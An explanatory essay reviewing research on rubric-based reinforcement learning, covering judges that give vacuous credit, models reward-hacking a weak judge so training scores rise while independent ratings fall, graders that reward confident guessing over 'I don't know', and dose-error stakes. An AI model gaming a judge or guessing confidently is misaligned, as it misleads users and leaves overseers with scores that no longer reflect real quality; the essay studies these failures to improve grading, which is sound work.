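A judge model that uses a rubric instead of counting words may still credit an answer for something the answer never provides. Fan and Yoon (2026) call this vacuous credit in *MetaRubric*. In one of their cases, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer only says that guidelines differ between regions, yet the judge marks the criterion as met.

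To measure how far credit depends on content, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had another model edit each of them in two ways. One edit deleted everything that fulfilled the criterion and kept the general remarks. The other served as a control, deleting general remarks and keeping the required content. The table shows how often the judge still gave credit:

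| Judge | Required content deleted | General remarks deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

If a judge followed the criteria, its values in the first column would be near zero. Some edits may have left traces of the required content, but that would explain the result only if it were true of most answers. Both judges seem to have responded largely to whether the answer was about the right subject.

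Such credit can make training reinforce an answer that it would otherwise make less likely. Suppose the four answers in a GRPO group earn 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and 0.2 of the second answer's reward is vacuous. The group's average is 0.45, so training reinforces the second answer. Without the vacuous credit, its reward would be 0.3 and the average 0.40, so training would make it less likely.

Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B with each judge on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. In both runs, the training reward rose while scores from three stronger judges on held-out conversations fell. The total weight of the criteria that the model fully satisfied also declined overall. However, they did only one training run with each judge.

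Their remedy has the judge score each criterion three times: on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required information or action, and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion's final score is the lowest of these. For example, an answer that states the wrong sample size fails even though it contains the required kind of information. Their full method also rewrites vague criteria during training, so "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location".

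On PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical abstracts, the full method beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points for three models. Its lead over the best of three other training algorithms was only 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points, so much of the gain was available without changing the rubric. Removing only the evidence checks lowered scores by 1.2 points on the hard part of HealthBench and 2.6 on a dental imaging test, so the checks seem to help somewhat. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the final rubric from the start scored 9.0 on the hard part of HealthBench, compared with 13.0 when the rubric changed during training.

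### Training against a weak judge

Vacuous credit is one of several ways a judge can be too generous. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked a judge's errors during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers with the same rubrics, but its scores did not affect training.

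Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit and calculated what share of them all three panel members rejected, weighted by importance:

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% at first, 65% at the end | 63% at first, 75% at the end |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

By the end of training, the weak judge gave most new credit for criteria that no panel member considered met. Repeating the medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave a similar rise of about 25 percentage points.

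The weak judge's own scores kept rising until the last or nearly the last checkpoint. The next table shows how the panel scored the models trained with the weak judge, and how the medical models from both judges did on HealthBench, which Mahmoud and colleagues used as an outside test. All scores run from 0 to 1:

| Step | Panel, medical (weak judge) | Panel, science (weak judge) | HealthBench (weak judge) | HealthBench (strong judge) |
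|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.302 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.330 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.357 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.353 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The model learned something from the weak judge, since the panel's scores rose for about 250 steps. After that they levelled off or fell slightly, but the training reward did not show this. The effect is milder than in Fan and Yoon's result, in which the panel's scores declined as the reward rose.

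A small weakness in a judge can matter a great deal once a model trains against it. On about 3,200 verdicts by medical experts, GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 76.3, and the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 on the same measure, which weights passes and fails equally. The panel is therefore far from perfect, and GPT-4o-mini is only about four points worse on a fixed set of answers. But training changes the set of answers, making those the judge overrates more common.

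Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly marked a criterion as met. In 36% of them, the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole, and in 35% it treated something implied or missing as if the answer had stated it. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related concept or merely the right topic. In all three categories, the judge gave full credit to a near-miss. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

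Developers without a panel could monitor the model's probabilities instead. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the model the rubric, had it write answers, then measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

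Using a better judge does not fix a poor rubric. After medical training with the strong judge, the models on the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. When they judged overall quality without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

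The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Under such rubrics, an answer that lists every required fact along with several false ones counts as nearly perfect. The trained model's answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational. Training with more weight on avoiding errors would test the explanation and is also the obvious remedy.

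### When "I don't know" scores like a mistake

A pass/fail grader gives an honest "I don't know" a zero, the same score as a confident error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this teaches models to guess, because guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining as long as the model considers some answer possible. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

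This grading increases guessing indirectly, through questions that the model cannot tell apart. On any one question, a wrong date and "I don't know" have the same reward, so the ratio of their target probabilities stays as it was in the starting model. But if the model's guesses are right on 30% of the questions it must treat alike, guessing has an average reward of 0.3 and abstaining has a reward of 0. With β = 0.25, training multiplies the model's odds of guessing on all these questions by e^(0.3/0.25), or about 3.3. The model therefore also guesses more often on the 70% where it is wrong.

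Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a mistake costs 3 points, so guessing pays only above 75% confidence. Giving t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one creates the same incentive. In the example above, a reward of 0.5 for abstaining would lower the odds of guessing by more than half.

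In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), the group tested how scoring affects the apparent value of a simple safeguard. A model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Kalai and colleagues tried this with four models on 4,326 factual questions. The table gives average scores without and with the safeguard. In the last column, each question also stated the scoring rule:

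| Model | Accuracy | Mistakes cost 1 point | Mistakes cost 1 point, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard looks harmful for every model when answers are scored by accuracy, and useful when mistakes are penalized. Stating the rule also helped without the safeguard, most of all for Grok 4, so the models could already adjust how often they guessed. But they did not adjust enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points per mistake, all four scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by never answering.

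In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), the grader gives an adjustable reward for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards significantly reduced incorrect answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

The choice of score also affects which current models look best. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis reported in autumn 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of hallucinations (confident false answers). Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, at 54, on the main index, which runs from −100 to 100 and penalises wrong answers but not refusals. In an earlier Artificial Analysis comparison, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, at 57%, while a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.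 These rankings do not show that grading caused the differences, since the models also differ in data, size and training methods.

### Errors with unequal stakes

Two wrong answers can look equally close to the right one but differ greatly in the harm they would do. If the reference is "Give 5 mg twice daily", the answer "Give 50 mg twice daily" shares four of its five words and has a ROUGE-1 score of 0.80, while the correct paraphrase "Give 5 mg two times a day" scores only 0.50.

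A numerical formula also fails here. Jha and Kumar designed theirs for school maths, where a wrong answer harms nobody. If the right dose is 5 mg, their formula would give a proximity of 0.53 to a tenfold underdose and 0.10 to a tenfold overdose. The result also depends on the unit. If the right dose is 0.5 mg, an overdose of 5 mg has a proximity of 0.18, but the same two doses in micrograms give 0.10. Which error is worse depends on the drug and the patient, which the formula doesn't take into account.

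In a rubric, other criteria can compensate for a dangerous error. If a rubric has eight equally weighted criteria and only one concerns the dose, an answer with the wrong dose can still score 0.875. At β = 0.25, the odds of the right dose over the wrong one then increase by a factor of only 1.6. If a wrong dose reduced the whole score to zero, the factor would be 55.

The medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the strong judge shows what such compensation can look like. The share of safety criteria it satisfied, such as advising the user to see a doctor, rose from 26% to 60%, the largest gain of any type of criterion. But judges without a rubric rated its safety slightly lower than before (5.61 out of 7, down from 5.76) and its factual correctness clearly lower. These ratings cover whole answers, so they don't show whether dangerous errors became more common.

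Fan and Yoon's method has two limits on how much an answer's strengths can make up for its weaknesses. It sorts criteria into four levels, from "nice to have" to things the answer must avoid, and never lets a lower level outweigh a higher one when it adjusts the weights. It also caps the total score according to how well the evidence supports the answer's claims as a whole, so unsupported claims reduce the reward even if no criterion covers them.

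The relative penalties for different errors matter most when the model is unsure. Suppose it assigns a 60% probability to 50 mg being right and 40% to 5 mg. Under pass/fail grading, 50 mg is the better answer. But suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a tenfold overdose loses 9, a tenfold underdose loses 1, and abstaining or asking for more information scores 0. The expected scores are then −3.0 for 50 mg and −0.2 for 5 mg, so the model does best to abstain or ask. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their simple scheme of right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out differences in severity between errors. They suggest stating the penalty in the question because judging the severity of each error is difficult and subjective.

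### Whether the damage spreads

Habits that a flawed grader rewards also appear outside the training data. The model trained with the weak medical judge got worse on HealthBench, which has its own prompts and criteria, and the model trained with the strong judge wrote longer answers there too. Giving credit to programs that merely ran also lowered success on held-out programming problems. These tests are all close to the trained task, so they do not show whether a model that learns to satisfy a lenient medical judge also becomes careless in other areas, such as legal advice or programming.

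They also measure only what models write, which can change without a change in how the model represents the answers. Abstention is an example, because a model may represent unanswerable questions differently from answerable ones and still answer them. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used the logits just before the first word of the reply, subtracting the highest logit among tokens that begin an abstention from the highest among all other tokens. The difference is the model's margin in favour of answering.

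On average over three sets of questions, a randomly chosen answerable question had a larger margin than an unanswerable one 81% of the time. Yet the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. A small classifier using the activations of selected model components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the margin at choosing between answering and abstaining. The models therefore contained information about answerability that their outputs did not fully reflect.

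This would be consistent with a grader that makes a model more likely to answer both kinds of question without erasing the distinction between them. But Nguyen and colleagues did not vary the grading, so the models may have answered too readily for other reasons, including pretraining.

An experimenter could separate the two possibilities by training copies of one model with graders that differ only in the credit for "I don't know". If the margin rises equally for all questions, the grader has changed when the model answers but not how well it separates answerable from unanswerable questions. If a new linear classifier trained on the hidden states also separates them less accurately, the grader has weakened the distinction inside the model as well.
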